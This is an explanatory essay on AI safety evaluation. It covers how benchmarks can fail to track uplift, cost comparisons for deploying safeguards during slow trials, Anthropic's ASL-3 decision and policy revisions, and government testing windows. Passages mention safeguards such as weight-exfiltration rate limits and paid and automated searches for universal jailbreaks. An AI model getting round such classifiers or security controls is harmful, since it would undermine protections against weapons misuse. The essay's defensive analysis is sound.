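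Researchers should also choose the models for these trials without regard to their benchmark results. If they test only models that the benchmark rates as dangerous, they won't learn when it has started to miss dangerous ones. Schultzberg recommends randomly selecting some of the changes that passed on a quick score and testing them on users. Trials on a fixed schedule would serve much the same purpose, as long as they included models that had passed the benchmark.

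### When models change in kind

A surrogate that works for one type of treatment may fail for another. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* explains that researchers must specify the outcome, population and class of treatment for which they consider a surrogate reasonable. Lower blood pressure is a fairly reliable surrogate when a new drug is similar to older ones, but researchers need separate evidence for a drug that works in a completely different way.

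Changes in AI models could matter as much. A model that answers typed questions depends on the novice to notice what went wrong. A model that watches through a camera might detect the mistake first, and an agent that controls laboratory equipment might hardly need the novice. All three could get the same score on a written virology test, so a relationship between test scores and uplift established with the first type of model could badly underestimate the uplift from the other two.

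Combining different types of model can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within each type. Suppose agents score higher than chatbots on a benchmark and also give more uplift, but within each type the score is unrelated to uplift. A graph of all the models together would slope upwards, and a developer might wrongly conclude that a chatbot with a slightly lower score was slightly safer. Schultzberg constructed two groups like this. The quick score explained none of the variation within either group but 81% when the groups were combined. In one of the groups, a decision rule based on the combined data wrongly approved changes about twice as often as it was supposed to.

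Standard validation may not reveal that a method will fail under new conditions. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, studied methods that use language models to predict human behaviour from descriptions of experiments. The methods had passed standard validation, but under new experimental conditions some predictions were wildly wrong or even reversed the true relationship. Such validation usually tests a method on held-back data from the same conditions as the rest of the data.

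Running trials every six months is therefore probably not the best schedule. Researchers would learn less from two trials of similar chatbots than from one trial of chatbots and another of agents that could run the equipment, held whenever those agents arrived. Developers usually know months before a release that a model will work in a new way, which would give researchers time to recruit novices and adapt the tasks.

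## Whether safety decisions have to wait for trials

Developers usually have to choose a model's safeguards before a trial ends. How much a slow trial harms that decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. If people treat a model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, slow evidence delays protection. If they treat it as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, slow evidence delays the release or makes the developer maintain safeguards the model may not need.

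### What each mistake costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that its benefits are worth $50 million a month. If it is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards causes an average of $200 million of harm a month. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm and cost $2 million a month, mainly because they sometimes block harmless requests. A 12-month trial will reveal whether the model is dangerous. The table shows what each choice costs over those 12 months, in millions of dollars.

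| Choice during the trial | If dangerous | If safe | Expected cost | Saved if the trial takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 2,400 | 0 | 240 | 107 |
| Release with safeguards | 264 | 24 | 48 | 11 |
| Hold the model back | 600 | 600 | 600 | 287 |

The last column assumes that the developer uses safeguards after the trial only if the model turns out to be dangerous. A faster trial saves a lot of money for a developer that has released the model unprotected or held it back, but very little for one that already has safeguards. Slow trials therefore do the most damage when no good safeguards exist.

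If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $H$ the monthly harm, $e$ the share of the harm that safeguards prevent and $C$ their monthly cost, safeguards are worth having when

$$p>\frac{C}{eH}$$

In the example, that is any chance above about 1.1%. A developer can establish that without a trial, because it only has to notice that it can no longer rule the risk out.

The example overstates the value of trials, since a real one may not settle the question, as Active Site's didn't. It may also overstate the value of safeguards. If the harm were above about $4.8 billion a month, the 10% that safeguards failed to prevent would make holding the model back the cheapest choice.

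### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4, and released the model with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required them if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was far enough below one. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this burden of proof dates from October 2024, when the company replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was well below the thresholds. It also lengthened the usual interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

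Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for biological weapons not to need the protections, but had improved on related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the protections to its next leading model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

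The quick tests distinguished Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation that had improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that none of this showed Opus 4 was dangerous.

The safeguards had two parts. Classifiers blocked a narrow range of help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The classifiers targeted long sequences of help rather than single facts, because experts had advised that AI would contribute mainly to long processes that take many exchanges. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and use a moderate amount of extra computing. In February 2026, Anthropic described the cost of the whole package as reasonable, so its choice resembled the second row of the table.

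Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still didn't know. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, wrote that the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It also lacked a strong argument that the risk was low, so the safeguards stayed. Anthropic now treats several newer models as able to help novices significantly, so at worst, acting early meant some months of unnecessary safeguards.

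Anthropic did something similar when it became hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found the assessment more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### How uncertainty changed the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment, partly because evidence was slow to gather.

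When it announced the change, Anthropic called its uncertainty about the thresholds a "zone of ambiguity". It wrote that its laboratory evidence was ambiguous "especially because" such studies finish after stronger models are available, so the delay was the main reason but not the only one. The Active Site trial was too small to have settled the question about Opus 4, even if its results had arrived the next day.

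Anthropic also gave two reasons unrelated to trials: governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and some of the safeguards planned for more capable models were very hard for one company to build. For example, it cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. It kept the stricter burden of proof as a recommendation that all leading developers make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but said it could not commit to following its industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic also began publishing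 an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Another objection is that if a developer has to show that a model is safe, unclear evidence should make it more careful. A developer that can cite unclear evidence as a reason to drop a commitment has reversed the burden of proof and has less reason to pay for a trial that might settle the question.

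One reply is that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it was using. It cited the ambiguity to explain why it had failed to persuade other companies and governments to act, and argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

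Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open in return. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't keep.

The reply works well for the risk from novices, where Anthropic kept its protection in place throughout. It works less well for more capable models whose safeguards don't exist yet, because the promise to stop was most of the protection. Anthropic would probably have dropped that promise even with a faster trial, since the political and practical problems would have remained. But clear evidence of large uplift might have helped Anthropic persuade a government to act, and the table leaves out the loss of that chance.

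The revised policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two narrow cases. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, both involve models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors can all make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

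### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still tighten the classifiers, limit the model to vetted organisations or withdraw it after a trial. The export-control order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No trial prompted the order, but the episode shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn and restored within three weeks.

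Withdrawing a model doesn't take back advice it has already given, and it doesn't work if someone has stolen the weights. The risk of theft is why the ASL-3 safeguards include security. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

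Waiting for a trial makes much more sense when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because afterward nobody can recall the copies or make their owners keep the safeguards.

| Choice | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights immediately | $1,200 million |
| Keep the model private for the 12-month trial, then publish the weights only if it is safe | $840 million |
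| Host the model with safeguards during the trial, then publish the weights only if it is safe | $154 million |

The last option assumes that if the model is dangerous, the developer keeps hosting it with safeguards. It also assumes that people benefit as much from a hosted model as from one they can download, but some researchers need the weights, and some companies can't send their data to a developer. Still, those users would have to gain a great deal from the extra year to make up the difference.

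A late trial can still inform decisions about publishing a model's weights, even if its result is out of date for the company that supplied the model. If models with published weights reach the same level of ability some months after the leading hosted models, a trial of a hosted model may finish before anyone has to decide whether to publish the weights of a similar one.

### Why safeguards should come before the trial

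If a developer starts building safeguards only after a trial finds danger, the building time adds to the evidence lag. Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated the safeguards seven months later. If it had waited for Active Site's results in February 2026 and then taken the same seven months, the safeguards would have been ready in September 2026, 16 months after Opus 4 came out. The results were so ambiguous that it might never have started.

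Safeguards also improve with use. Anthropic gave this as one of its two reasons for acting early. The other was to have safeguards ready before it needed them. As Anthropic moved its classifiers from research into its products, it reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. It also paid outsiders to look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably get around all the protections, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

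Much of this work can be automated, unlike a novice's practice. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to be able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with reward programmes that had run from April to September. Automation can make early protection better and cheaper even if it doesn't shorten laboratory trials.

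The protection appears to have been needed. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The company could act without knowing whether those users would have succeeded, which is what a trial would have been meant to test.

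Early protection is harder to justify when it gets in the way of ordinary use. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a dangerous virus, but millions want help writing a persuasive letter. A classifier that blocked persuasion would stop many legitimate requests even if it worked, so it is more important to have evidence of how much harm persuasive models do before deciding to use one. Some other safeguards would be too expensive to build early, such as security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

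### How long governments allow for testing

Official testing periods are too short for a long trial. Under a June 2026 executive order, the US government is to get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, through a voluntary framework. The Active Site trial took participants eight weeks, so a similar trial that started when access began would be only about half finished at release. A persuasion trial that collects data in one or two weeks could fit, as could a two-day planning trial, if the researchers prepared everything beforehand.

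The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about methods. Its examples of ways to evaluate a model include human uplift studies, question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations. Companies choose methods that suit the risk, so they can follow the Code without running a human trial. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for an evaluation for most risks and methods. That is twice as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, but half as long as Active Site's laboratory phase.

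The Code also exempts a model from independent outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect new or greater risks from it. This is a sensible use of benchmarks, since it relies on them only to compare a model with one that people already understand. A new leading model will normally score higher and so won't qualify. Like Google DeepMind's check on new versions, the exemption could let through a model that had become more persuasive without scoring higher.

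These periods are better suited to checking evidence than to producing it. A government with 30 days could ask whether anyone has run a trial on an earlier model, what the new model does differently, and whether its safeguards would be good enough if the uplift were large. To get a trial of the new model, the government would need access to a snapshot at least a month earlier and a laboratory with novices ready to start.

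### Slower releases

Developers could release models less often instead of making trials faster. Some began to discuss this seriously in late 2026. Anthropic suggested in its October roadmap that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development, and it plans to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

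Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and societies, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

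A pause could give researchers time to test the model that the public will get. If a laboratory, tasks and novices are ready, four months might be enough for eight weeks of practice, the analysis and a private report. But if nobody starts a trial, the developer will end the pause knowing no more about uplift than before, although it may have better safeguards.

Holding back an upgrade also costs less than the earlier example suggests, because people can keep using the existing model. If the upgrade adds $10 million a month in benefits rather than $50 million, holding it back costs less than releasing it with safeguards once the potential harm exceeds about $800 million a month, rather than $4.8 billion.

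However, a company that pauses releases can keep improving its internal models, so its next public model may differ more from anything researchers have tested, unless the company releases the version that was in the trial. A pause also does little to reduce the risk that AI speeds up AI research, because that risk comes from the internal models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

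One company's pause also has a limited effect on how often stronger models appear. Suppose three companies each release a model every 12 weeks, evenly spaced, so that a new one arrives every four weeks. If one company stops, a new model arrives every six weeks on average, which is still too soon for an eight-week trial to finish. If a law made all three companies wait 24 weeks between releases, the average gap would be eight weeks, just long enough for the participants to finish their practice.
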